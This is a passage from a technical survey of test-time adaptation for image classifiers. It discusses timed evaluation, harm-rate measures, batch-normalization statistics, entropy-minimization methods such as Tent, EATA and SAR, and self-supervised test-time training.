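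*Tempora* criticizes this protocol for assuming that a second model can run alongside the first at no cost, which is often unrealistic on small devices. It also defines the speed of the stream relative to the model's own speed, whereas a camera's frame rate doesn't depend on the model. *Tempora* replaces it with three scenarios measured in milliseconds:

- Hard deadlines. Batches arrive at fixed intervals, as from a set of surveillance cameras. The system has one model and can hold one waiting batch. If it falls behind, it loses batches, and each lost batch scores zero.
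- An impatient user. Someone waits for each answer, for example while a phone tags photographs. The system answers everything, but accuracy counts for less as the delay grows. If d is the extra delay, λ the normal processing time and T the user's patience threshold, each batch's accuracy is multiplied by 1/(1 + d/(T − λ)). An answer is worth half as much when the total wait reaches T.
- A fixed budget. A drone inspecting crops can afford only so many seconds of adaptation before its battery runs down. It adapts until the budget is gone, then freezes the model in its current state and carries on. The score is the average accuracy over both phases.

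The main experiment tested nine adaptation methods, with their default settings, on ResNet-50 and all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 5. It applied 16 time limits to each corruption (five arrival rates, five patience thresholds and six budgets), which gave 240 evaluations per method. Without a time limit, CMF was the most accurate method on ten of the 15 corruptions. With time limits, another method was more accurate than CMF in 211 of the 240 evaluations, and CMF did worse than the source model in 79. ETA, a close relative of EATA, was not the most accurate on any corruption without a limit, but it was the most accurate in 103 of the evaluations with time limits.

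The results for the tightest deadline show why. Batches arrived every 39.9 milliseconds, just slow enough for the source model to keep up:

| Method | Time per batch | Batches served | Accuracy on those served | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 38.7 ms | 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Re-estimated statistics | 41.1 ms | 97.2% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| Tent | 97.1 ms | 41.2% | 40.3% | 16.6% |
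| ETA | 97.7 ms | 41.0% | 45.6% | 18.7% |
| CMF | 160.1 ms | 25.1% | 46.0% | 11.5% |

Tent took about 41 milliseconds to produce its answer and another 56 to complete the gradient step, during which it couldn't accept a new batch. The simplest method performed much better than the others.

A break-even rule follows from the scoring. Let a0 be the fixed classifier's accuracy and a the adapting system's accuracy on the share α of batches that it serves. Lost batches score zero, so the adapting system's overall score is αa. The fixed classifier serves every batch and scores a0. The adapting system therefore wins only if

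αa > a0, or equivalently a > a0/α

Suppose a fixed classifier scores 18% and an adapting system scores 40% on the batches it serves. They break even when the adapting system serves a fraction α = 0.18/0.40 = 0.45 of the batches, so it can lose just over half of them and still match the fixed classifier. Tent served 41% and fell short. If the scores are instead 76% and 80%, the break-even point is α = 0.76/0.80 = 0.95, and the adapting system can lose only one batch in 20. If it served half the batches, it would have to score 152% on them to break even, which is impossible.

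Dividing the time between batches by the time needed to process and adapt to one gives an estimate of α before the system is built. For Tent, this is 39.9/97.1, or 0.41. Under the break-even rule, adaptation outperforms the fixed classifier only if the ratio of adapted accuracy to fixed accuracy is greater than the ratio of the time needed per batch to the time between batches.

The rule is right only if a lost batch counts as zero accuracy. If a fallback model at least as accurate as the source model can handle lost batches without adding overhead, the adapting system is more accurate than the fixed classifier whenever a is greater than a0. A car may also photograph the same stop sign in 20 consecutive frames, so losing half of them could make very little difference.

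Gradient-based methods also did poorly in the other two scenarios. With a patience threshold of 50 milliseconds, ETA's accuracy fell from 48.4% to 7.2%, while re-estimated statistics still gave 28.4%. With a budget of one second, gradient-based methods stopped adapting within about 20 of the 781 batches. All but one then fell to 0.1% accuracy, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes, because they had collected too little data for their normalization statistics. The exception, SHOT-IM, kept the source model's statistics and stayed at 32.2%.

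These results depend on the hardware and the chosen limits. When batches arrived at a quarter of the fastest rate, the ranking of methods almost matched the ranking without a time limit. Ordinary benchmark rankings are much more reliable for systems with that much spare time.

### Measures

Adaptation can raise mean accuracy substantially while lowering accuracy in some conditions. When Yu and colleagues applied CoTTA to the vision transformer, its mean accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 31.6% to 44.4%, but its accuracy on snow fell from 15.8% to 2.9%. Such failures show up in the harm rate, which is the share of test conditions in which adaptation lowers accuracy below the source model's, and in worst-case accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any condition. In this example, worst-case accuracy fell from 12.0% to 2.9%.

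Guha Majumdar and Saha found that Tent did harm in six of 75 conditions, a harm rate of 8.0%, while re-estimated statistics and EATA each did harm in seven (9.3%). The harm occurred in mild versions of brightness, fog, contrast and defocus blur, where the source model was already at least 90% accurate. The harm rate counts all 75 conditions equally, but a real car spends most of its time in mild conditions. Adaptation could therefore do harm far more than 8% of the time, although each loss might be small. Weighting each condition by how often the system will encounter it gives a more useful figure.

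In a harm rate, a loss of 0.1 points also counts the same as a loss of 13 points. An accuracy of 90% measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.3 points, so a 0.1-point loss could be due to chance. The size of each loss should therefore appear beside the count.

Even within a condition, adaptation can introduce new mistakes without lowering accuracy. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) measures these with the negative flip rate, the share of all images that the source model labeled correctly and the adapted model gets wrong. A two-point gain in accuracy might mean that adaptation corrected 3% of images and introduced errors on 1%, or that it corrected 22% and introduced errors on 20%. The second system would be much less predictable for anyone who had learned when to trust the original.

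### Checklist

1. Test every severity of the artificial corruptions, at least one natural shift, and unshifted images.
2. Add a stream in which the mix of classes changes.
3. Run all four baselines on the same images, with similar limits on time and memory.
4. Use the batch size, input order and resets that the deployed system will have, and repeat the test with several orders.
5. Write down the tuning rule in advance. Use about 100 labeled images from the new conditions if possible, exclude them from the final test, and label any oracle result as an upper limit.
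6. Test the chosen settings on a stream at least as long as the system will run without a reset.
7. Measure processing time on the intended hardware, including the time after each answer when the system can't accept new input.
8. Decide what a late or missing answer costs, then calculate the break-even share of batches.
9. Report mean accuracy, harm rate and worst-case accuracy together, with the largest loss relative to the source model and the negative flip rate.

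## Updating normalization statistics and minimizing entropy

The simplest adaptation method in the comparisons above re-estimates a network's normalization statistics and takes no gradient steps. Tent and its successors also take gradient steps that lower the entropy of the predictions. These methods usually leave more than 99% of the network's weights unchanged.

### Batch normalization

Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in *Batch Normalization* (2015) to speed up training. With these layers, a leading ImageNet classifier reached its original accuracy in 7% of the training steps.

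An image network typically slides small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a grid of activations called a channel, and a batch normalization layer rescales each channel separately:

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

x′ = γx̂ + β

Here μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance over every image in the batch and every position in the grid, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns the scale γ and the shift β during training.

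During training, the layer computes μ and σ² from each batch. After training, a fixed classifier uses averages saved from the training data, so the label it gives an image doesn't depend on the other images in the batch.

In new conditions the saved statistics can be badly wrong. Suppose one channel had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in clear weather, but has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 in fog. With the saved clear-weather statistics, an activation of 5 normalizes to (5 − 0)/1 = 5, far outside the range that later layers usually received in training. With statistics from foggy images, it normalizes to (5 − 3)/2 = 1, which is within that range.

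Re-estimation makes this correction in every normalization layer during the forward pass and changes no weights. All the layers matter. In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) found that the network did worse with new statistics in only the last normalization layer than with the saved ones.

The correction works only if the shift mainly changes the means and variances of the activations. If fog has completely hidden a sign's edges, rescaling can't recover them. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) found that updating the statistics raised ResNet-50's mean accuracy over ImageNet-C's 75 artificial corruption conditions from 39.2% to 50.7%, and improved all 25 network designs they tested. They concluded that the features these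 networks rely on are usually still present in a corrupted image.

### When a batch misleads the estimate

A mean computed from a few images is unreliable. If each image contributed one independent activation to the foggy channel, the estimated mean would have a standard error of 2/√n for n images, which is 1 for four images and 0.25 for 64. Real layers average over many positions in each image, which reduces the error, but by less than if the positions were independent, because nearby positions tend to have similar activations.

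Schneider and colleagues found that ResNet-50 needed about eight images before new statistics beat the saved ones, and that the benefit leveled off after 16 to 32. For smaller batches they suggest blending the two:

μ̄ = (N μ_s + n μ_t) / (N + n)

σ̄² = (N σ_s² + n σ_t²) / (N + n)

Here μ_s and σ_s² are the saved statistics, μ_t and σ_t² come from the n new images, and N sets the weight of the saved statistics, measured in images. The correction grows with n. If N = 16 and the new estimates are accurate, the activation of 5 in the foggy channel normalizes to 4.4 when n is 1, 2.2 when n is 16, and 1.4 when n is 64.

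With even a single image, this blend reduced ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7% to 71.4%. Full re-estimation reduced it to 62.2%. The mCE is a network's error divided by that of AlexNet, an early image network.

A large batch can also give misleading statistics if it contains only one class. Suppose that the foggy channel detects octagons, and that its activation is 5 for stop signs and 1 for other signs. In a batch with equal numbers of each, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, so stop signs normalize to 1 and other signs to −1. If the batch contains only stop signs, the mean is 5 and they all normalize to 0. Subtracting the mean has removed the evidence that these are stop signs, along with any shift caused by the fog. Consecutive video frames of one sign could easily have this effect.

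One remedy is to collect statistics from a varied batch and then stop updating them, so that predictions no longer depend on the other images in their batch. Nado and colleagues computed statistics from the first batch of each corruption and reused them for all later batches of that corruption, and performance fell only slightly. However, a car using this method would have to detect when the weather changed and collect new statistics.

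Batches that mix several conditions cause a different problem, because no single mean and variance suits every condition. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together, new statistics reduced the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. But Nado and colleagues found that new statistics still improved calibration on mixtures of up to 19 corruptions, meaning that the network's confidence matched its accuracy more closely.

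### Natural shifts and heavily trained networks

Corruptions are a favorable test for re-estimation because they affect every image in a similar way. Natural shifts are less regular. ImageNet-V2 is a second set of test photographs, collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Its images are somewhat harder, but their activation statistics are much the same. Nado and colleagues found that re-estimating the statistics reduced accuracy on it from 62.0% to 58.3%. Schneider and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.1% on paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of ImageNet's classes. Error stayed above 99% on photographs that people had selected because they fool networks.

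The benefit can also vanish when the source model has seen enough varied data. Schneider and colleagues found that new statistics lowered the mCE of a ResNeXt-101 network trained only on ImageNet's 1.2 million images from 66.6% to 56.7%. When the network was first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, its mCE barely moved, from 51.7% to 51.6%, and a larger version got worse, from 45.7% to 47.3%. Nado and colleagues likewise found that new statistics harmed a network pretrained on 300 million images. They suspect that its saved statistics already reflected many images resembling the corrupted ones.

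Training on altered copies of images (augmentation) did not remove the benefit in the same way. New statistics still raised accuracy from 58.1% to 64.5% for the most robust ResNet-50 that Schneider and colleagues tested, which was trained with two kinds of augmentation. A robust source model may therefore still benefit from new statistics, but engineers should first test a heavily pretrained one with its saved statistics.

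### Tent

Wang and colleagues designed Tent to use an ordinary trained classifier without its training data. For each batch it does the following:

1. Run the images through the network, computing μ and σ² from the batch at each normalization layer.
2. Output the predictions.
3. Compute the entropy H of each prediction and average it over the B images in the batch, L = (1/B) Σ_i H(p_i).
4. Take one gradient step on the scale and shift of every channel, γ ← γ − η ∂L/∂γ and β ← β − η ∂L/∂β, leaving all other weights frozen.
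5. Keep the new γ and β for the next batch.

On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues used batches of 64 images and a learning rate η of 0.00025. They adjusted only γ and β because the source model's weights are the system's only remaining record of the training data, and large changes could destroy it. Updating all the weights never improved on the source model. But the best choice of parameters to update depends on the shift. On a harder task, in which a network trained on computer-rendered objects had to recognize real ones, Tent reduced error from 56.1% to 45.6%, and updating everything except the final classifier reduced it to 39.6%.

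Entropy does not depend on which class is correct. Suppose a classifier gives "stop" a probability of 0.6 and "yield" 0.4. Changing these probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3 reduces the entropy from 0.67 to 0.61 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). The true loss falls from 0.51 to 0.36 if the sign is a stop sign, but rises from 0.92 to 1.20 if it is a yield sign.

The gradient shows which images have the most influence. For two classes, let s be the first class's score minus the second's, and let p be the probability of the first class. Then

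dH/ds = −s p(1 − p)

A step that lowers entropy always moves s away from zero, which raises the probability of whichever class is already ahead. The gradient of the entropy with respect to s is zero when the classes are tied, largest in magnitude when the leading class has a probability of about 82%, and close to zero again near certainty. Its magnitude at 82% is more than twice that at 60% and about five times that at 99%.

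A network could reduce the entropy of a single prediction to zero by assigning all the probability to one class. Tent makes this harder by averaging entropy over a batch and adjusting only parameters that all the images share. The fairly confident images then strongly influence how the network treats the uncertain ones.

### Why lower entropy often means higher accuracy

Wang and colleagues justified their method by pointing out that confident predictions are more often correct. If most of the confident predictions are right, they can move the shared parameters in a direction that corrects some of the others. However, across the conditions of CIFAR-100-C, changes in entropy had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with changes in the true loss.

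An experiment in *The Entropy Enigma* (Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) suggests that correct predictions are not the main reason for Tent's success. The researchers took ImageNet images with moderate artificial noise and removed every image that the network initially labeled correctly, about 45% of the total. They ran Tent on the rest and measured accuracy on a separate set. Accuracy rose by 10.5 percentage points, compared with 12.4 points when they left the correctly labeled images in. It still rose by 7.9 points when they removed every image whose true class was among the network's top ten guesses.

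In their explanation, lowering entropy pulls embeddings (the lists of activations that describe each image near the end of the network) into tighter clusters. At first the clusters stay close to the embeddings of training images from the same classes, so the final layer can label more images correctly. After many steps the clusters drift away from the training embeddings, and accuracy falls.

To test this, Press and colleagues ran Tent for 50,000 steps on three collections of corrupted images and studied 16 classes in detail. The clusters tightened in over 98% of cases, both while accuracy was rising and while it was falling. During the rise, more tightening was associated with larger gains (a correlation of 0.70), and during the fall, more drift from the training images was associated with larger losses (−0.79).

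On this account, even an image that the classifier mislabels can help. A foggy stop sign classified as "yield" may still lie near other foggy stop signs, and drawing the group together can make it easier to separate from other images. The correlations are consistent with this account but can't prove that clustering causes the gains. An engineer also can't use them to decide when to stop adapting, because the number of steps before accuracy peaks varied with the data. On a long stream, the second phase can end in collapse.

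Press and colleagues also used their finding to estimate a source model's accuracy without labels. They adapt the model on new images and record which of 1,000 predicted labels change, giving more weight to labels that the model was initially confident about. Many changes suggest that the images were poorly clustered before adaptation, and so that the source model was inaccurate. Across 23 datasets, the estimates were off by 5.75 percentage points on average. They were off by 18 points on images of classes that the model didn't know, so they are a poor guide to whether classes are new.

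Runs that reach nearly the same low entropy can also differ widely in accuracy. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran an entropy-based method called DeYO five times on the same blurred images, one at a time, changing only the random seed. Final entropy was almost identical, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy was the second least accurate. A single run in such a setting could therefore be off by several percentage points in either direction, and an engineer can't pick the best run by its entropy.

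### Safeguards in EATA and SAR

*Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022) introduced EATA, which modifies Tent by selecting which images may contribute to an update and by discouraging important weights from changing much.

The first filter removes uncertain images because EATA's designers found that adapting on high-entropy images can reduce accuracy, according to *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024). A common entropy threshold is 0.4 ln C for C classes, or about 0.92 nats for ten classes and 2.76 for 1,000. A second filter removes redundant images, whose predicted probabilities closely resemble the running average of those already used. This avoids unnecessary updates when, for example, many images show nearly identical speed-limit signs.

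To protect the source model's knowledge, EATA adds a penalty to the entropy loss:

λ Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ_i⁰)²

Here θ_i is the current value of an adjustable weight, θ_i⁰ is its value in the source model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_i, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight on images like the training data. The penalty keeps weights that matter a lot for clear-weather signs near their original values and lets those that matter little move freely. The engineer needs some ordinary images to estimate F_i. Without the penalty, the method is ETA, which did well in *Tempora*'s timed tests.

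The filters can improve results on large benchmarks. On ImageNet-C, *Tempora* found ETA more accurate than Tent on the batches it served, though no faster. The reason the filters help is less clear. Press and colleagues found that Tent still worked without the images the network was most sure about, which suggests that the filters help more by excluding harmful updates than by finding correct labels.

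SAR, from *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), keeps the entropy filter and also searches for flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the entropy. For example, the losses x² and 100x² both reach their minimum of zero at x = 0, but moving x by 0.1 from there raises the first to 0.01 and the second to 1. A model at a flatter minimum, like that of x², is less likely to fail when the next noisy batch shifts its weights.

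SAR therefore minimizes the worst entropy in a small neighborhood of radius ρ:

min_θ max_{‖ε‖ ≤ ρ} H(θ + ε)

For each image that passes the filter, SAR temporarily moves the weights in the direction that raises entropy fastest. It computes a second gradient there, which takes extra time, and applies that gradient to the original weights. SAR also tracks a moving average of the entropy and restores the source model's weights if the average falls below a threshold, because a model that is almost certain about every image has often started to give them all the same label.

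### COME and other objectives

Filtering excludes some images from adaptation, but the remaining images still push the model toward certainty. *COME* (Zhang, Bian and colleagues, 2024) changes the objective instead. Softmax describes a prediction as one set of probabilities, such as 0.6 and 0.4. COME uses a Dirichlet distribution, which describes a range of possible probabilities and how much evidence supports them.

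For example, Dirichlet distributions with parameters (6, 4) and (60, 40) both average 0.6 and 0.4, but the probability of the leading class typically varies by about 0.15 around its average in the first and only about 0.05 in the second. Ordinary entropy is the same for both predictions. COME can distinguish them, and it encourages the model to make less confident predictions when an image is unreliable. It also places a lower bound on entropy that depends on the data, so the model can't reduce its loss indefinitely by becoming more certain. Engineers can substitute this objective for ordinary entropy in existing methods. COME addresses overconfidence, but it can't detect the mistake if the source model assigns strong evidence to the wrong class.

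Another approach discourages the model from giving every image the same label. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) lists mutual information maximization among the alternatives to plain entropy minimization. It minimizes

(1/B) Σ_i H(p_i) − H(p̄)

where p̄ is the average prediction over the batch. The first term rewards confidence about each image, and the second rewards variety across the batch. If a model confidently labels every sign "stop", both terms are zero. If it confidently labels half of them "stop" and half "yield", the loss is −0.69, which is better. On a motorway where nearly every sign really is a speed-limit sign, this objective would push some correct labels toward other classes.

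Shamsi and colleagues address the variation between runs by adapting several copies of the normalization weights and averaging their predictions. A penalty keeps the copies from becoming too similar. They report gains of 1 to 4 percentage points over existing methods in difficult settings, such as mixed corruptions and batches of one image. Adapting several copies takes more computation, so a fair comparison would give the other methods the same amount.

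### How much the gradient step adds

Guha Majumdar and Saha separated the contribution of new statistics from that of Tent's gradient steps. They tested a WideResNet-28-10, a wide 28-layer network with batch normalization, on every condition of CIFAR-10-C. They used batches of 200 images and started each condition from a fresh copy of the source model. Mean accuracy at each severity was:

| Severity | Fixed classifier | New statistics | Tent |
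|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 81.3% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% |
| 4 | 67.6% | 83.4% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% |

Tent's extra steps were most useful where the fixed classifier did worst. On the hardest condition, severe impulse noise (random black and white pixels), the fixed classifier scored 27.1%. With new statistics it scored 63.7%, and with Tent 67.0%.

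These averages depend heavily on the mix of corruptions. Tent gained 28 points on noise but only 5 on the weather group, which includes fog, partly because the fixed classifier was already fairly accurate there. The gain for the road-sign classifier should be closer to 5 points.

In the few mild conditions where adaptation hurt performance, Tent hurt it most. On the mildest change in brightness, Tent lost 1.1 points, while re-estimating the normalization statistics alone lost 0.8. When conditions have hardly changed, re-estimation replaces good statistics with noisier ones, and Tent's gradient step then alters weights that already worked well.

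A system might avoid some of this harm by checking how far the statistics have moved. For one channel, a suitable distance is

W = √((μ_s − μ_t)² + (σ_s − σ_t)²)

In the foggy channel, this distance is √(9 + 1), or about 3.2. Schneider and colleagues averaged a normalized version of it over the network and found that the average rose with the classifier's error. They used it to predict accuracy, not to decide when to adapt, so an engineer would have to test it for that purpose.

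Tent's lead at every severity suggests that it has a small but real advantage on this benchmark. Guha Majumdar and Saha warn that the ranking of the adaptation methods is uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals for their mean gains overlap widely (9.4 to 15.1 points for new statistics and 10.3 to 16.3 for Tent). But those intervals are wide mainly because some corruptions are much harder than others. Both methods faced the same 75 conditions, so an interval for the difference between them in each condition would be a better test.

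Their result for EATA is weak evidence about how the method performs with suitable settings. EATA differed from new statistics alone by an average of only 0.09 points, which they attribute to filters that discarded most images. The threshold of the redundancy filter probably explains this. The filter rejected any image whose predicted probabilities had a cosine similarity above 0.05 with the running average. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. If the average is spread evenly over C classes, every prediction has a similarity of at least 1/√C. With ten classes that minimum is 0.32, so the filter would reject every image once the average had evened out. With 1,000 classes the minimum is 0.03, so a confident prediction can pass.

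On six of the corruptions, the accuracy of new statistics rose steadily from 82.3% with batches of 32 to 83.6% with batches of 512, while Tent's accuracy peaked at 85.1% with batches of 128 and fell to 84.8% with batches of 512. Larger batches give better statistics but leave fewer gradient steps for the same number of images, which may explain the difference, although the experiment did not vary the two separately.

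This study tested one network on one dataset of small images, so the share of the gain achieved without gradients could differ for other networks or datasets. The table below compares results at severity 5. The first row is from Guha Majumdar and Saha, the next two are from Wang and colleagues, and the last is from the benchmark by Yu and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Fixed classifier | New statistics | Tent | Share of gain from statistics |
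|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, wide network | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10-C, 26-layer network | 59.2% | 82.7% | 85.7% | 89% |
| CIFAR-100-C, 26-layer network | 32.8% | 57.4% | 62.7% | 82% |
| ImageNet-C | 18.2% | 31.7% | 43.8% | 53% |

The comparison is not exact because, in the second and third rows, Tent adapted to all the test images before labeling them, which probably helped it. Even so, new statistics account for most of the gain on ten classes but only about half on 1,000 classes. The 2026 result agrees well with the original paper on the same benchmark, but it doesn't justify dismissing gradient steps on larger problems. Neither new statistics nor gradient steps are guaranteed to help on natural shifts. Wang and colleagues found no improvement from Tent on ImageNet-V2 or on a similar re-creation of the CIFAR-10 test set.

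### Networks without batch normalization

Group normalization and layer normalization rescale activations using statistics from the current image alone. Group normalization computes these statistics over groups of channels, while layer normalization, which is common in transformers, computes them over all channels. Neither method needs saved statistics, so there are none to re-estimate, and other images in the batch can't affect a prediction.

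Replacing batch normalization with group normalization gives a network some robustness from the start, but it rules out updating the batch statistics, the way to gain more robustness with the least computation. Schneider and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with group normalization, which had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 72.4% on ImageNet-C. With batch normalization, the mCE was 76.7% using statistics saved from training and 62.2% using statistics recomputed from the test images. They suggest that activations still shift in networks without batch normalization, but that the problem is spread through the weights and is harder to correct.

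The ranking changed when conditions varied from image to image. On the shuffled corruptions, group normalization had an error of 57.3%, compared with 60.9% for batch normalization with new statistics. On ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects in unusual poses and settings, their errors were 70.8% and 76.0%. Group normalization, which normalizes each image separately, may therefore be better for a system that receives photographs from many cameras at once, and batch normalization for one whose conditions stay constant, such as during an hour of fog.

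Tent's gradient step can still run on these networks, because their normalization layers also have scales and shifts. It can also use a single image at a time, though that can be unstable, as the five DeYO runs show. For networks without suitable normalization weights, Niu and colleagues list other things to update, including the inputs, small added modules and, in vision-language models, the text prompt.

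Without batch statistics, all of the gain has to come from the gradient steps, and it can be large. In the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, EATA gained 33 points with the vision transformer, which is more than any of Tent's gains in the table above.

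## Training on a self-supervised task at test time

Entropy minimization trains on the classifier's own predictions, so it can reinforce confident mistakes. Test-time training instead uses a self-supervised task, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. The update helps only if improving at that task also improves classification.

### One feature extractor, two heads

Sun and colleagues split an image network partway through. The layers before the split form a shared feature extractor with weights θ_e. Two branches, called heads, follow it. One classifies the image, with weights θ_m, and the other predicts whether someone has rotated it by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, with weights θ_s. The method works as follows:

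1. Before deployment, train all three parts together on labeled images, minimizing the sum of the classification loss ℓ_m and the rotation loss ℓ_s.
2. When a new image arrives, make a batch of randomly cropped and mirrored copies, rotate them, and predict the angles.
3. Take a gradient step on the rotation loss, θ_e ← θ_e − η∇ℓ_s. The standard version repeats steps 2 and 3 ten times.
4. Classify the original image with the updated extractor and the unchanged classification head.
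5. Restore the original weights (standard version), or keep the new ones for the next image (online version).

The rotation task can affect the classification only through the shared extractor. Because each batch contains copies of a single image, its batch normalization statistics would be poor, so the researchers used group normalization. They found that the online version didn't work at all with batch normalization.

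The fair opponent is the same jointly trained network with its weights frozen. Averaged over the 15 corruptions at severity 5, accuracy was:

| System | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C, fog only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, trained on classification only | 65.4% | 13.4% | 15.3% |
| Fixed, jointly trained | 66.7% | 14.4% | 17.0% |
| Test-time training, standard | 69.0% | 16.4% | 20.0% |
| Test-time training, online | 79.6% | 33.7% | 47.6% |

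Updating the network on one image and then discarding the update gained about two points over the fixed network. Keeping the updates gained another 11 points on CIFAR-10-C and 17 on ImageNet-C. Most of the benefit therefore came from accumulating updates over thousands of shuffled images with the same corruption. On uncorrupted images, both versions stayed within 0.3 points of the jointly trained network.

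The online version also had lower error than the fixed network when Sun and colleagues gradually increased the noise over the stream. Gains on natural shifts were smaller. On frames from video clips, accuracy rose from 63.5% to 63.8% with the standard version and to 64.3% with the online version. On CIFAR-10.1, a re-created CIFAR-10 test set with 2,000 images, the standard version reduced error from 16.7% to 15.9%. That improvement is only 16 more images classified correctly.

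### When a step on one task helps the other

A small step on the rotation loss changes the classification loss by approximately

−η (∇ℓ_m · ∇ℓ_s)

where the dot is the inner product, found by multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results. If the inner product is positive, the classification loss falls. If it is negative, the loss rises.

Suppose the extractor has two weights and the classification gradient is (1, 0). If the rotation gradient is (0.6, 0.8), the inner product is 0.6, and a step with η = 0.1 moves the weights by (−0.06, −0.08) and lowers the classification loss by about 0.06. If the rotation gradient is (−0.6, 0.8), the inner product is −0.6, and a step with the same η raises the classification loss by about 0.06. The rotation loss falls by about 0.1 in both cases, so an engineer who sees only that loss can't tell which update helps classification.

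Sun and colleagues prove that one step lowers the classification loss for an image under these assumptions:

- The classification loss is differentiable and convex in the weights. It is also β-smooth, which means that moving the weights by some distance changes its gradient by at most β times that distance.
- Neither gradient is longer than some bound G.
- The inner product is greater than some positive number ε.
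- The learning rate is ε/(βG²).

The learning rate matters because the approximation holds only near the current weights. If β = 4 in the first example, smoothness gives an upper bound of −0.6η + 2η² on the change in the classification loss. With η = 0.125, the loss must fall by at least 0.04. With η = 0.5, the upper bound is +0.2, so the loss might rise even though the gradients have a positive inner product.

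The limit just used follows from smoothness alone, so it matters little that deep networks are not convex. A more serious problem is that the inner product can't be calculated in use, because the classification gradient depends on the missing label. The researchers calculated it on labeled test data for all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C. Its average in each condition had a correlation of 0.93 with the improvement from the standard version and 0.89 with the improvement from the online version. This is good evidence that agreement between the gradients explains where the method works, but an engineer would need labeled images from the new conditions to check for that agreement.

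### How the method fails

*TTT++* (Liu, Kothari and colleagues, 2021) showed that test-time training can be harmful under severe shifts. In a toy problem, a small network was trained to classify points by which of two interlocking crescents they belonged to. Its auxiliary task was to predict which side of a straight line each point lay on. After training, it was over 99% accurate on both tasks. The researchers then moved and rotated the points in 150 ways. Ordinary test-time training worked well after mild shifts, but its benefit shrank quickly as the shifts grew. In one severe case, it pushed the boundary between the classes further from its correct position.

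The auxiliary loss only requires features that suit the auxiliary head. It doesn't stop the extractor from moving them to a region where the classification head is unreliable. In an extreme case, after a long period of adaptation, the features might retain no more information about the class than the auxiliary label provides. If the features and the mix of labels otherwise match those in training, Liu and colleagues show that accuracy becomes

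Σ_s P(s) Σ_k P(k | s)²

where s is the auxiliary label and k the class. Suppose there are two classes and each auxiliary label goes with one of them 90% of the time. Accuracy is then 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. If the link is only 70%, accuracy is 58%. A randomly chosen rotation angle reveals nothing about the class, so with ten equally common classes, accuracy in this extreme case would be 10%, the same as guessing.

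TTT++ makes two changes. First, it stores the mean μ and covariance Σ of the training features, and penalizes updates that move the new features' mean μ′ and covariance Σ′ away from them:

ℓ_s + λ(‖μ − μ′‖² + ‖Σ − Σ′‖²)

In the full method, this penalty applies to the outputs of both the extractor and the auxiliary head. A queue of features from recent batches makes the estimates more reliable when batches are small. Second, TTT++ replaces rotation with contrastive learning, which trains the network to produce similar features for two altered copies of one image and different features for different images. In the severe toy case, TTT++ raised accuracy from 50% to 93%.

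Liu and colleagues measured these error rates on real images with a ResNet-50. In VisDA-C, a network is trained on computer-rendered objects and tested on photographs of real ones.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10.1 | VisDA-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | 29.1% | 12.1% | 58.7% |
| New normalization statistics | 15.7% | 14.1% | 48.1% |
| Tent | 12.6% | 13.4% | 42.7% |
| Test-time training on rotation | 14.3% | 11.0% | not listed |
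| Feature alignment alone | 11.9% | 12.1% | 39.6% |
| Contrastive learning alone | 10.7% | 9.7% | 25.7% |
| TTT++ | 9.8% | 9.5% | 22.5% |

Training on rotation prediction did worse than Tent on corrupted images but better on CIFAR-10.1, where Tent and re-estimating the normalization statistics both increased the error. Feature alignment has a weakness similar to that of methods that rely on batch statistics, because the mean and covariance of the features also change when the mix of classes changes.

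The table has only one fixed classifier, although the methods used different training tasks, so some of the advantage of contrastive learning may come from better training before deployment. *MT3* (2021) jointly trained a network on classification and a task similar to BYOL, in which the network predicts the features of one altered copy of an image from another copy. Even without adaptation, this network was 7.3 percentage points more accurate than the one trained on rotation prediction. Ordinary test-time training then made it 0.5 points less accurate on average, and taking ten steps instead of one lowered accuracy further. *MT3* therefore changes the training before deployment so that a single step on the auxiliary task improves classification.

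Joint training may be necessary, though it isn't sufficient. *Test-Time Training Can Close the Natural Distribution Shift Performance Gap* (2022) applied test-time training to reconstructing images from incomplete measurements. A model trained without the self-supervised task gained little or nothing from adapting on it at test time. Adaptation also overfitted to the single input unless it stopped early, so the method held back some of the measurements to decide when to stop.

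### Reconstructing hidden parts of the image

Predicting an image's rotation can be too easy or too hard. The horizon in an outdoor photograph shows the angle, while a frog photographed from above looks plausible at every angle. The task is also hard for some road signs, such as no-entry signs, which look the same upside down.

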